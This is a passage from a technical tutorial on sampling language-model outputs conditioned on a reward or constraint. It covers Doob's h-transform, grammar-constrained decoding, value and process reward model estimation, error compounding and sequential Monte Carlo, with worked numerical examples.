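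The sampler can multiply each next-token probability by the value of the resulting prefix and rescale, so it does not need the denominator. It can also avoid evaluating all 50,000 candidates by drawing a token from the base model and accepting it with probability proportional to its value. Rohatgi and colleagues call this action-level rejection sampling. The number of token draws grows with the length of the response times the step-level coverage. For 20 steps with at most a doubling at each, it takes about 40 token draws instead of up to a million whole responses.

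### One quantity, several names

Multiplying the transition probabilities of a random process by these ratios is Doob's h-transform, and probabilists call $h$ Doob's h-function. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, call $h$ the expected future potential and note that it is also known as the optimal twist function. In Bayesian terms, $h$ is the likelihood of the condition given the prefix. *Posterior Inference in Sequential Models with Soft Value Guidance* describes $\log h$ as a "backward message" because it carries information from the end of the text to earlier steps.

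These names refer to the same information on different scales. The table gives each version for prefix A under the exponential tilt from the previous section, with reward 1 for correct answers, 0 for wrong ones, and $\beta = 0.5$. The value is $h(A)$ = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7.389 = 1.639.

| Name | In terms of $h$ | At prefix A |
|---|---|---|
| Doob's h-function, optimal twist, expected future potential, exponentiated soft value | $h(s)$ | 1.639 |
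| Probability of eventually passing the acceptability test | $h(s)/\Phi_{\max}$ | 0.222 |
| Soft value, backward message | $\log h(s)$ | 0.494 |
| Regularised value, in units of reward | $\beta \log h(s)$ | 0.247 |

The regularised value is the best score on the KL-penalised objective starting from that prefix. At A, it lies between the average reward of the base model's continuations, 0.1, and the highest reward any continuation can reach, 1. The average and the maximum are also called "value" in reinforcement learning, and Rohatgi and colleagues add a footnote to distinguish their value from the maximum.

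Using the average or maximum reward in place of the regularised value can badly distort the output. At $\beta = 0.1$, the exact rule gives A a probability of 0.444. Using the average reward weights A by $e^{0.1/0.1}$ and B by $e^{0.5/0.1}$, which lowers A's probability to 0.068. The maximum reward is 1 after either token, so using it leaves A's probability at 0.8.

The average reward is the right choice when something other than the model writes the rest of the text. Suppose the second token is the output of an external tool that returns x or y at random with the probabilities given above. The tilted distribution still makes y certain after A, but no sampler can make the tool return y. Dai and Du identify this as a general problem with tilting whole trajectories, because the tilt also shifts the environment's randomness towards high-reward outcomes. If the tool's probabilities stay fixed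 and only the first token can be chosen, the optimum weights each token by the exponential of its average reward divided by $\beta$, and 0.068 is the correct probability for A. When the model writes every token, appending a token has only one possible result, so a sampler can achieve the tilted distribution.

When rewards arrive during generation, some authors define the soft value of a prefix to cover only future rewards, whereas $h(s)$ averages the potential of the entire response, including the part already written. $\log h(s)$ is then the soft value plus the reward collected so far (with the sum divided by $\beta$ if the rewards are not already scaled). A next-token rule written with this soft value must add the reward of the current step, which the ratio of $h$ values already includes.

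### Blocking dead ends without looking further ahead

The most common way to enforce a rule during generation is to block every token after which success is impossible and rescale the probabilities of the rest, without using $h$. In grammar-constrained decoding, a parser determines which tokens to block. Blocking is practical for regular expressions and context-free grammars, where efficient algorithms can check tens of thousands of candidate tokens in parallel. Loula and colleagues point out that it is not practical for checks such as running generated code on a test case.

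In the two-token example, both A and B can lead to a correct answer, so blocking changes nothing at the first step. At the second step, blocking forces y after A and x after B. Every response is then correct, but the output is Ay with probability 0.8 and Bx with probability 0.2, whereas the target gives 0.444 and 0.556.

For example, suppose the model is writing a query for a database with only two columns, `customer_id` and `client_name`. The model starts the column name with `customer` 80% of the time and then usually writes `_name`, which would be an error. A parser that checks tokens against the column names allows `customer`, because a valid column starts that way, and then forces `_id`. The query therefore selects `customer_id` 80% of the time, although the model would have written `_name` 82% of the time without the parser. The exact rule would have made `customer` less likely from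 the start.

The same analysis covers any method that scores prefixes and rescales at each step. Let $\psi(s)$ be the score of a prefix, equal to the potential once the response is complete. The sampler uses

$$q(x \mid s) = \frac{p(x \mid s)\,\psi(sx)}{\psi(s)\,C(s)}, \qquad C(s) = \sum_x p(x \mid s)\,\frac{\psi(sx)}{\psi(s)}.$$

Along a response the scores cancel as before, but the per-step constants $C$ do not:

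$$q(w) = \frac{p(w)\,\Phi(w)}{\psi(s_0)\,C(s_0)\,C(s_1)\cdots C(s_{T-1})}.$$

The target has the single number $Z$ in place of this denominator. The two distributions are therefore equal if and only if the per-step constants multiply to the same number on every response the sampler can produce. If $\psi = h$, the averaging property makes every constant equal to 1. Blocking dead ends means setting $\psi = 1$ for any prefix that can still succeed. Each constant is then the share of base probability that remains after blocking, which is 1 at the prompt, 0.1 after A and 0.5 after B. The products are 0.1 for Ay and 0.5 for Bx, so the sampler over-represents Ay by a factor of five relative to Bx.

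Loula and colleagues call the sampler's distribution the local product of experts and the target the global one. They correct the difference by weighting each finished response by the product of its constants, which the sampler has already computed. In the example, weighting gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for Ay and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for Bx, which restores the 4 to 5 ratio. The average weight, here 0.18, also estimates $Z$.

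Blocking is sometimes exact without any correction. Rohatgi and colleagues analyse a base model that writes a fixed number of letters, choosing each uniformly from a, b and c, with a rule that bans c. Blocking c leaves two thirds of the probability at every step, so the product of the constants is the same for every response.

If the length can vary, even this simple rule causes a distortion. Suppose the base model picks a, b, c or the end marker with probability 1/4 each. Blocking c gives the other three options probability 1/3 each, so responses average two letters, compared with one under the target. Every permitted unfinished prefix has value 1/2 and every permitted finished response has value 1, so the exact rule leaves a and b at 1/4 and raises the end marker to 1/2. Blocking makes responses too long because it doesn't account for the chance of writing c at each further letter.

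Rohatgi and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, for a one-sentence story without the letter "e" and examined responses of 32 tokens. Only 6 of 10,000 unconstrained responses met the conditions. Blocking tokens that contain an "e" kept the letter out, but in one story someone wanted to buy "two hamburgars". The sampler had started a word that it could not finish correctly. The exact next-token rule would make such a start less likely, because the base model would nearly always complete the word with an "e".

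Their implementation drew 32 candidate tokens per step and drew again if all of them contained an "e". One 16-token response took 148,251 steps, or about 4.7 million candidates. The sampler must have reached a prefix where the permitted tokens had almost no probability under the base model. The target distribution would give the response a much lower probability because of such a prefix, but blocking alone applies no penalty for it.

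### Lower temperature is not a power of the whole response

Because of the same mismatch, the power distribution, proportional to $p(w)^\alpha$, differs from sampling at temperature $1/\alpha$. Temperature sampling raises each next-token probability to the power $\alpha$ and renormalizes at every token. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du describe the belief that the two are equivalent as a common misconception.

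With $\alpha = 2$ in the example, lowering the temperature gives A a probability of 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.941. The power distribution instead squares the probabilities of the four complete responses. Those that start with A have a combined weight of 0.72² + 0.08² = 0.5248, and those that start with B have 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.02, so A gets a probability of 0.963.

Karan and Du describe the difference as a sum of powers compared with a power of a sum. Factoring the sum shows what lower temperature leaves out:

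$$\sum_w p(w)^\alpha = p(sx)^\alpha \sum_w p(w \mid sx)^\alpha,$$

where both sums cover the responses that begin with $sx$. Lower temperature uses only the first factor. When $\alpha = 2$, the second factor is the probability that two independently written continuations are identical. That is 0.82 after A and 0.5 after B, so the correct weights are 0.64 × 0.82 and 0.04 × 0.5. The power distribution favours tokens after which the base model is confident about the rest of the response, and lower temperature ignores this.

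The gap is small here, but *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* proves that the total variation distance between the two distributions can come arbitrarily close to 1, even for two-token responses. For example, suppose the base model starts with *a* one time in eleven and then always continues the same way. Otherwise it starts with *b* and picks one of 10,000 equally likely second tokens. At $\alpha = 2$, the first token is *a* 1% of the time under lower temperature and 99% of the time under the power distribution. Lower temperature favors *b* because it is the more likely first token, while the power distribution favors *a* because every complete response that starts with *b* is very unlikely.

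Karan and Du argue that this built-in lookahead helps with reasoning, where a token can look good on average but lead only to unlikely continuations. The benefit depends on likelier responses being correct more often.

### Next-token models as energy-based models

The exact rule works for any potential, so generating text token by token does not limit which distributions over whole responses a model can represent. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise by proving a one-to-one correspondence between models that score whole responses and models that score next tokens.

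They write the total score of a response as a sum of step scores $r(s, x)$, with the base model's log-probabilities already included. The matching next-token model has logits (the scores that a softmax turns into probabilities) given by

$$q(s, x) = r(s, x) + V(sx), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_x e^{q(s, x)}.$$

No text follows the end marker, so $V$ drops out there. The soft value at the prompt is $\log Z$. In the example with $\beta = 0.5$, the logit of A is ln 0.8 + 0.494 = 0.271 and the logit of B is ln 0.2 + 1.434 = −0.175. The softmax gives A a probability of 0.61, matching the target. In reinforcement learning, this recursion is called the soft Bellman equation, and Blondel and colleagues show that for text it follows from the chain rule of probability alone.

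The correspondence is relevant to a dispute over whether models trained to predict the next token can plan ahead. Blondel and colleagues prove that, for data from any distribution over whole responses, the logits of the best next-token predictor include the soft value of all possible continuations. The model learns $h$ implicitly from samples, without anyone having to compute it. In tests on tiny synthetic languages, where they could calculate the normalising constant exactly, a next-token Transformer and one that scored whole sequences converged to the same minimum loss.

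Their proof assumes a model that can represent any function. They acknowledge that a real network has to learn both the immediate score and a summary of all possible continuations, with only the text so far as input. They also show that the KL divergence of the target from the model is at most $2T$ times the largest logit error, where $T$ is the maximum length. For a response of 1,000 tokens, using this bound to guarantee a divergence below 0.1 requires every logit to be within 0.00005 of its exact value. Learning $h$ implicitly also requires samples from the target, which are what an inference-time method is meant to produce.

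### Why exact values are usually out of reach

According to Blondel and colleagues, converting next-token logits into step scores takes time proportional to the length of the response, while explicitly converting scores into logits takes time exponential in the length. The second conversion starts with the finished responses and works backwards through the tree of possible responses, which is far too large to search in full.

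A cleverer algorithm cannot avoid the problem in general. Suppose the base model writes $n$ random bits, and the potential is 1 if those bits satisfy a given logical formula and 0 otherwise. Checking a finished response is quick. But the value at the prompt is the number of solutions to the formula divided by $2^n$, so computing it is at least as hard as any problem in the class NP. Just deciding whether the value is above zero is the satisfiability problem, which has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. For such a potential, even blocking every dead end is intractable. Grammar-constrained decoding can block dead ends only because a parser can tell whether a prefix has a valid completion.

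If the sampler can learn about the potential only by submitting finished responses, the problem is hard whether or not P equals NP. Suppose the base model writes 30 random bits, and one secret string has potential 1 while every other string has potential 0. Each failed attempt rules out one string and gives no other information about which first bit is better. Finding the secret string takes about 537 million attempts on average, however much computation the sampler does between attempts.

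These are worst cases, and some values are easy to compute. If the base model looked only at the last two tokens and the rule needed little memory, many prefixes would share the same value, and a program could calculate each shared value once. Modern language models condition on everything written so far, so two prefixes rarely have exactly the same distribution over continuations. This obstacle remains even for a rule as simple as checking text for the letter "e", because the value of a prefix depends on every continuation the model might write.

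Rohatgi and colleagues note that an approximate value is sometimes tractable when the exact one is not, and practical systems usually rely on a heuristic or learned estimate. The most direct way to estimate the value is to sample completions from a prefix and average their potentials, which is unbiased but slow when success is rare. In the letter-avoidance task, where 6 responses in 10,000 succeed, estimating the value at the prompt to within about 10% would take roughly 170,000 completions.

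## Estimating the value of a partial response

The exact next-token rule needs $h(s)$, the average potential of the responses that the base model would write from prefix $s$. A sampler can estimate this by generating completions during inference, or developers can train a value model in advance to estimate it from the prefix. The rule depends only on the ratios between candidate tokens' values, so an estimate that is off by the same factor for every candidate leaves the token probabilities unchanged.

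The table shows what the main estimators output after each first token in the two-token example, where only Ay and Bx are correct. It assumes unlimited data and perfect training. The last two estimators do not estimate $h$.

| Estimator | What it needs | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over sampled completions (rollouts) | Many completions of each prefix | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Regression on outcomes | Scored base-model responses | 0.1 | 0.5 |
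| Soft Bellman loss | Prefixes from any source, base-model probabilities | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Contrastive twist learning | Samples from the target | 0.1*c* | 0.5*c* |
| Odds from a target-or-base classifier | Samples from the target and the base model | 0.556 | 2.778 |
| Probability ratio of a tuned model to its base | A model already tuned to the target | 0.556 | 2.778 |
| Step-correctness model | Labels for individual steps | 1 | 1 |
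| Reward model for finished responses | Preferences between responses | anything | anything |

Here *c* is any positive constant, and the step-correctness row assumes that A and B are both valid first steps.

### Rollouts

Rollouts need no training, and the number required is easy to calculate. With a pass/fail potential, $n$ rollouts give a relative standard error of $\sqrt{(1-h)/(nh)}$. For $h(A) = 0.1$ this is $3/\sqrt{n}$, so prefix A needs 900 rollouts for a relative standard error of 10%. Prefix B needs 100. A sampler that compares 20 candidate tokens with 900 rollouts each, at 200 tokens per rollout, generates 3.6 million tokens to choose one. Softer potentials vary less, so they need fewer rollouts. Under the exponential tilt with $\beta = 0.5$, prefix A needs about 137.

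Developers often use rollouts to label training data instead, with only a few per prefix, so the labels are noisy. With eight rollouts, a prefix of value 0.1 has no successes 43% of the time. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) warns that a model trained to match the observed success rate may overfit to this noise, and recommends treating the label as a count of successes out of a number of trials.

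The estimate also depends on the kind of label. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) distinguishes soft labels, the share of completions that succeed, from hard labels, which are 1 if at least one completion succeeds and 0 otherwise. Only soft labels average to $h$. With eight completions, hard labels average 0.57 after A and 0.996 after B, so a fivefold difference in value shrinks to less than twofold. More completions shrink it further, because both averages approach 1.

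The method in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) needs only one completion per candidate token and no training. It treats the tokens of that completion as independent, which makes it easy to compute the average embedding of similar completions. It then uses the verifier's gradient to make a first-order estimate of the verifier's average score over those completions. The method's outputs met constraints on toxicity, sentiment and topic more than 95% of the time. But the estimate covers only completions similar to the one generated, and the method can't use a verifier that has no gradient, such as a unit test.

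### Regression on outcomes

FUDGE, the classifier-guided method of Yang and Klein, labels every prefix of a training response with the outcome of the whole response. A 200-token response therefore provides 200 training examples. Each label is 0 or 1, but the output that minimises squared error or cross-entropy is the average label for the prefix, which is $h$. Nine in ten of the examples that start with A have label 0, so the best output for A is 0.1.

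This works only if the base model wrote the continuations, as Zhao and colleagues point out. If the training set consisted of correct solutions written by people, every label would be 1, so every estimate would be 1 too.

A guided sampler reaches prefixes that the base model rarely writes, so a value model trained only on prefixes from the base model has little data on them. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts each training response with the current guided sampler, switches to the base model at a random point and records the outcome. Adding a second round of this raised validation accuracy from 82.3% to 83.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 67.4% to 68.5% on the harder MATH set.

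Cross-entropy suits pass/fail outcomes better than squared error. Squared error penalizes an estimate of 0.002 when the truth is 0.001 as much as an estimate of 0.501 when the truth is 0.5. But the first mistake doubles a token's weight, while the second barely changes it, and cross-entropy penalizes the first about 150 times as much. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, replacing their loss with squared error lowered scores by 0.9 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MATH.

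The value model can be much smaller than the generator. A 1-billion-parameter value model raised the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on MATH from 60.6% to 63.1%. The computation needed also depends on the value model's design. A model that takes the prefix with a candidate token attached must score each candidate separately, while a model with an output for every vocabulary token scores them all at once. Zhou and colleagues found the first design about one point more accurate.

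### Average reward and soft value

Regression on outcomes gives $h$ only if the labels are the potential. When the potential is $\exp(r/\beta)$, some systems use the reward $r$ as the label and exponentiate the predicted average afterwards. As noted in the previous section, this can distort the output badly when $\beta$ is small. The effect is milder at $\beta = 0.5$. The average rewards are 0.1 after A and 0.5 after B, which give weights of $e^{0.2} = 1.221$ and $e^{1} = 2.718$, and A's probability becomes 0.643 instead of the exact 0.610. By Jensen's inequality, the exponential of the average is never larger than the average of the exponentials. The shortfall depends on how much the reward varies between completions, so the shortcut undervalues tokens that occasionally lead to excellent results relative to tokens that reliably lead to mediocre ones.

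Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, use the average reward. Their "prefix scorer" predicts $\bar r(s)$, the average reward of the base model's completions, and their sampler multiplies each next-token probability by $\exp(\bar r(sx)/\beta)$. At each prefix, this maximises

$$\sum_x q(x \mid s)\,\bar r(sx) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

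over next-token distributions $q$. The rule is therefore optimal for a sampler that controls one token and leaves the rest to the base model. But the sampler goes on to control every later token as well, which the objective ignores. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their token-by-token objective is more restrictive than the usual one for whole responses. Zhao and colleagues show how the same scorer can estimate $h$: the user makes the potential itself the reward. The sampler should then multiply by the score directly, without exponentiating it.

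A small tree from Zhou and colleagues shows how much the two rules can differ. The left branch always gives a reward of 0.1. Under the base model, the right branch gives 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.05. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the average-reward rule always goes left and gets 0.1, while the exact rule always goes right and then takes the path with reward 1. Zhou and colleagues also state that the exact rule's KL divergence from the base model approaches $\ln(1/p_R)$, where $p_R$ is the base model's probability of going right. This omits the second step, where the exact rule always takes a path that the base model takes with probability 0.05. The correct limit is $\ln(20/p_R)$, so in the limit the average-reward rule is further from the base model only if the base model goes left less than about 5% of the time.

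In experiments with 8-billion-parameter models, the exact rule beat the average-reward rule by 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points on GSM8K and MATH. The average-reward rule's KL divergence from the base model was also two to three times that of the exact rule.

With pass/fail rewards, the correction requires no retraining. If $g(s)$ is the predicted success rate from a prefix, then

$$h(s) = 1 + g(s)\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1),$$

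which gives 1 + 0.1 × 6.389 = 1.639 after A. Graded rewards are harder because two prefixes with the same average reward can have different values of $h$. Zhou and colleagues suggest dividing the reward range into bins and predicting the probability of each, after which one trained model serves any $\beta$.

*Transfer Q\** (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) criticises Controlled Decoding for a different reason, its use of the base model's completions. It instead averages the reward over completions from a model already tuned with a KL penalty. For sampling from the tilted distribution, however, base-model completions are correct, provided that the average is over exponentiated rewards. Completions from a perfectly tuned model at $\beta = 0.5$ have an average reward of 0.451 after A. Subtracting the KL penalty for those completions, 0.204, gives the regularised value of 0.247.

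Their sampler then applies the exponentiated average to the tuned model's next-token probabilities, which already include the tilt. With the same strength for both, A's probability falls to 0.398. Chakraborty and colleagues report up to 1.45 times the average reward of Controlled Decoding. This makes sense for a method that seeks higher reward, but it is not evidence that the method samples more closely from the original target.

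### Learning from samples of the target

The target gives prefix $s$ probability $p(s)h(s)/Z$, so $h$ also measures how much more common a prefix is under the target than under the base model. Contrastive twist learning, introduced by Zhao and colleagues, uses this relation. For each prefix length, a value model $\psi$ defines a distribution proportional to $p(s)\psi(s)$, and training minimises the KL divergence from the target's distribution over prefixes to this one. Each update moves the parameters in the direction

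$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\nabla \log \psi(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{p\psi}[\nabla \log \psi(s)],$$

where the second average is over the value model's own distribution. The update raises the scores of prefixes that the target produces more often than the value model does, and lowers the others.

Suppose training in the example starts with $\psi = 1$ everywhere. The value model's distribution then gives A probability 0.8, while the target gives it 0.444, so the update lowers A's score and raises B's. Training stops when $\psi(B)$ is five times $\psi(A)$. Training does not determine the factor common to both scores, which can differ between prefix lengths but cancels when the sampler compares next tokens.

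The difficulty is obtaining samples from the target. Rejection sampling provides exact samples if responses are accepted often enough. Otherwise, Zhao and colleagues generate responses with the current value model and weight them by the true potential, but this works poorly until some of the responses are good. Infilling tasks, where the condition is a given ending, avoid the problem because any text the base model writes is an exact sample from the target defined by its own ending.

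SIXO, another method that Zhao and colleagues adapt, trains a classifier to tell target prefixes from base-model prefixes. With equal numbers of each, the ideal odds that a prefix came from the target are $\pi^*(s)/p(s) = h(s)/Z$, or 0.444 / 0.8 = 0.556 for A. The sampler must use these odds. Using the classifier's probabilities, 0.357 after A and 0.735 after B, would give A a probability of 0.660 instead of the target's 0.444. Training SIXO's classifier requires examples of successful responses, whereas FUDGE's classifier predicts whether a response will succeed.

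A tuned model can supply the same ratio without a classifier. If tuning reaches the target exactly, the tuned model's probability for a prefix divided by the base model's is $h(s)/Z$. For a single token, the ratio is $h(sx)/h(s)$, the factor by which the token changes the value. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method that uses the logarithm of this single-token ratio as a reward for partial text. The method requires running two language models, and any failure of the tuning carries over into the values. When the tuned model is available, the method has limited appeal because a user can sample from that model directly.

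### Bellman losses, and two kinds of error

The remaining way to learn $h$ uses its averaging property, $h(s) = \sum_x p(x \mid s)h(sx)$. A soft Bellman loss penalises the squared difference between $\log \psi(s)$ and $\log \sum_x p(x \mid s)\psi(sx)$, and ties the value of a finished response to its potential. Path-consistency losses impose the corresponding condition over several tokens at once. The training prefixes can come from any source, and summing over next tokens removes some of the randomness in rollout labels. However, the value model must score the whole vocabulary at every training prefix, and most of its training targets are its own estimates, which change as it learns. Zhou and colleagues avoid this kind of training because it is known to be unstable with deep networks.

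Replacing the sum with a single sampled token saves computation but introduces a bias, because the loss then fits the average of the logarithms rather than the logarithm of the average. This repeats the average-reward mistake at each token. At the prompt, it gives exp(0.8 ln 0.1 + 0.2 ln 0.5) = 0.138, while the true value is 0.18.

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, distinguish two ways an estimate $\hat h$ can be wrong:

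$$\text{global error: } \frac{\hat h(s)}{h(s)}, \qquad \text{local or Bellman error: } \frac{\hat h(s)}{\sum_x p(x \mid s)\,\hat h(sx)}.$$

A ratio of 1 means no error, and ratios of one half and 2 count as equally large errors. Global error compares an estimate with the true value, while local error compares it with the estimates one token later.

Suppose the estimates are 0.2 after A, 0.5 after B and 0.26 at the prompt. The local error at the prompt is 1, because 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.26, but the global error there is 0.26 / 0.18 = 1.44. The mistake comes from the estimate after A, where both errors are 2. If instead the estimate for every unfinished prefix is twice the correct value, the global error is 2 at all of them, and the local error is 1 except at the last step.

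Small local errors can compound into a large global one. Errors of 1% at each of 100 steps, all in the same direction, multiply to a factor of 2.7. Conversely, if the global error is at most a factor of $1 + \varepsilon$ everywhere, the local error is at most a factor of $(1 + \varepsilon)^2$.

According to Zhu and Lu, soft Bellman and path-consistency losses control local error, while regression on outcomes controls global error. This holds only loosely in practice, because training reduces the average error over the prefixes in its data, whereas Zhu and Lu's guarantees concern the worst error over all prefixes. How these errors build up over a response also depends on the sampler.

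### Reward models trained on finished text

ARGS scores prefixes with a reward model trained on complete responses instead of training a value function. Such reward models usually learn from pairs of responses under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one response to the other is a logistic function of the difference in rewards. Rashid and colleagues prove that this training does not constrain the scores of partial responses. A reward model could fit the preferences perfectly and still score every unfinished prefix zero, in which case it would not guide the base model until the last token.

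The theorem shows that good prefix scores are not guaranteed, and experiments suggest that real networks often do not generalise well enough to produce them. Rashid and colleagues trained a reward model on prefixes instead, and it outperformed both ARGS and Controlled Decoding across three text-generation datasets, with results similar to those of full fine-tuning. In an example from Chakraborty and colleagues, the prompt asks for JavaScript code to convert 31 to binary, and ARGS produces a list of further conversion exercises with no code.

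The repair cuts both responses in a preference pair to the same length and treats the beginning of the preferred response as preferred. With enough data, the difference between two prefix scores then reflects how often a continuation of one beats a continuation of the other. The scores are now meaningful, but they are still not soft values. Suppose the base model writes all the training responses, and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with the example's rewards divided by $\beta = 0.5$. A continuation of B beats a continuation of A 65.2% of the time, which gives B 1.876 times the weight of A. The probability of A is then 0.681, further from the exact 0.610 than the average-reward rule's estimate. Rashid and colleagues prove that their next-token rule is a ratio of two different tuned distributions, one for each prefix length, so it does not match any single distribution over whole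 responses.

*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) also finds that existing reward models lead to poor choices when extending partial text. It proposes a reward model that scores all next tokens in one call and rates a prefix by its best possible completion. This suits a search for the highest reward, but for sampling it has the same flaw as the maximum reward in the previous section, since A and B would get equal scores.

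### Process reward models

Process reward models score the intermediate steps of a solution, but the score can mean two different things. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines it as the probability that a step is correct, and notes that other work uses the term "process reward model" for models that estimate the probability that a partial solution will reach the right answer. This second probability is $h$ for a pass/fail potential, and *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection* (2025) calls models that estimate it value-based process verifiers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reserves "process reward model" for models that score step correctness and treats value functions separately.

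A perfect judge of step correctness may still estimate $h$ poorly. A proof might begin with a valid substitution that leads to algebra the base model gets right only 2% of the time, so its value is 0.02 even though the step is correct. A solution with an arithmetic slip could have a value of 0.3 if the model often checks its work and fixes such slips. In the two-token example, if A and B are both valid first steps, perfect step labels leave A's probability at 0.8, just as blocking dead ends does.

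Multiplying the step scores doesn't solve the problem, because the product estimates the probability that every step so far is correct, which cannot rise as the solution gets longer. The value $h$ must rise after some tokens if it falls after others, because its average over the possible next tokens equals its current value. In the example, it rises from 0.18 to 0.5 when the model writes B.

Training labels often mix the two quantities. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) combines rollout success with a language model's judgment of the steps. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes process advantage verifiers, which add a bonus for the progress a step makes, as measured with a second model. Such scores may select good solutions, but multiplying next-token probabilities by them does not produce the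 tilted distribution.

Real process reward models also tend to give scores that are too high. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that they often give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps. It traces this partly to the training data, where even failed solutions usually contain many correct steps before the first serious mistake. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) finds that state-of-the-art process reward models often overestimate the chance that a partial solution will eventually succeed. It defines success relative to the language model that will finish the solution, so a score that is accurate for a strong model will be too high for a weak one.

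Overestimating every value by the same factor would be harmless, but errors are rarely that uniform. A model can rank every prefix correctly and still give the wrong proportions. If it returned the square root of $h$, its scores would be 0.316 after A and 0.707 after B. A search that keeps the higher-scoring prefix would still choose B, but a sampler would choose A 64% of the time instead of 44%.

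## Sampling when the value estimates are wrong

Most guided decoders use the exact next-token rule but replace the true value $h$ with an estimate $\hat h$. This procedure, called token-by-token tilting, never revises a sampled token, so errors in the estimates carry through to the output.

In the two-token example, suppose a value model gives 0.2 after A, twice the true value of 0.1, and correctly gives 0.5 after B. The sampler then starts with A with probability 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.10) = 0.615, instead of the target's 0.444. If the sampler uses the true potential for the last token, every response is still correct, but the total variation distance from the target is 0.171.

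### How small errors build up

Rohatgi and colleagues show how much worse this gets with length. Their example is again the model that picks $T$ letters at random from a, b and c, with c banned. Under the target, a and b are equally likely at every position. Suppose the value estimates are too high by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ whenever the latest letter is a, and correct otherwise. Token-by-token tilting then writes a with probability $(1+\varepsilon)/(2+\varepsilon)$ instead of 1/2.

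With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a response of 100 letters contains 52.4 a's on average instead of 50. This surplus is too small to detect from one response, because chance alone moves the count by about 5. The surplus grows in proportion to the length $T$, while the chance variation grows with $\sqrt{T}$, so at 10,000 letters the surplus is 238 and the chance variation is about 50. The total variation distance is about 0.19 at 100 letters, 0.55 at 1,000 and 0.98 at 10,000. It is of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{T}$ until it nears 1.

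This is also the worst possible rate when every estimate is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the truth. Each next-token distribution then has a KL divergence of at most order $\varepsilon^2$ from the correct one, which adds up to at most order $\varepsilon^2 T$ over $T$ steps. Total variation distance grows no faster than the square root of KL divergence, so it is at most of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{T}$. Every response still obeys the ban, and the errors affect only the relative probabilities of the allowed responses.

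The errors in Rohatgi and colleagues' other construction come from a one-bit delay and do not look random. The base model generates $T$ fair bits, and the potential is $e$ raised to the number of ones, so under the target each bit is 1 with probability 0.731. The value estimate for a prefix is the exact value of that prefix without its last bit, and it is never off by more than a factor of 1.86. But because the estimate is the same whether the newest bit is 0 or 1, the sampler favours neither, and its output has the same distribution as the base model's. A 100-bit response therefore has 50 ones on average instead of the target's 73. A real value model could behave like this if its estimates reflected a mistake only after the following step.

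Errors do not build up if the estimates are consistent with one another. If $\hat h$ is the exact value function of some other potential, token-by-token tilting draws exactly from the distribution tilted by that potential, so the only error in the output comes from the error in the potential. Regression on outcomes does not enforce this consistency, but estimates that come from the probability ratio between a tuned model and its base have it automatically. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest this is why such estimates seem to guide generation better than separately trained value models.

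Zhu and Lu show that if the local, or Bellman, error is at most a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ everywhere, the total variation distance between token-by-token tilting and the target is at most $2T\varepsilon$. To guarantee a distance of at most 0.1 over 100 steps, the local errors must therefore be at most 0.05%. The bound grows with $T$ instead of $\sqrt T$ because local errors can compound along one branch of the tree, leaving the first choice off by a factor of $(1+\varepsilon)^{T}$.

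### Weighting finished responses

Importance weighting corrects the proportions afterwards. The sampler draws $N$ complete responses from a proposal distribution $q$, gives each the weight $p(w)\Phi(w)/q(w)$, and returns one at random with probability proportional to its weight. With the faulty estimates above, Ay gets weight 0.08 / 0.615 = 0.13 and Bx gets 0.10 / 0.385 = 0.26. Bx is therefore twice as likely as Ay to be returned when each is drawn once, which offsets the surplus of Ay among the draws.

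The correction is exact only in the limit of many responses. With $N = 1$, the only response is chosen whatever its weight, so the output is Ay 61.5% of the time. This rate falls to 53.7% with two responses and 46.3% with ten, compared with 44.4% under the target.

Long responses need far more samples. Loula and colleagues note that the number needed for a good approximation is exponential in the KL divergence between the target and the proposal. In the delayed-value construction this divergence is 0.111 per bit, so 100 bits require roughly $e^{11.1}$, or 66,000, samples, and every further 100 bits multiply that number by 66,000. Most of the computation goes to finishing responses whose weight was already too low to matter halfway through.

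### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) applies the same weights during generation. It keeps $N$ partial responses, called particles, and repeats three operations until all of them are finished:

1. Extend each particle $s$ by a token $x$ drawn from a proposal $q(x \mid s)$.
2. Multiply the particle's weight by
$$\frac{p(x \mid s)}{q(x \mid s)} \cdot \frac{\hat h(sx)}{\hat h(s)}.$$
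3. Resample: draw $N$ particles from the current ones, with repetition and with probability proportional to weight, and make all weights equal.

If the proposal is the base model, the weight for each step is $\hat h$ after the step divided by $\hat h$ before it. At the end, the sampler replaces $\hat h$ with the true potential and returns one particle.

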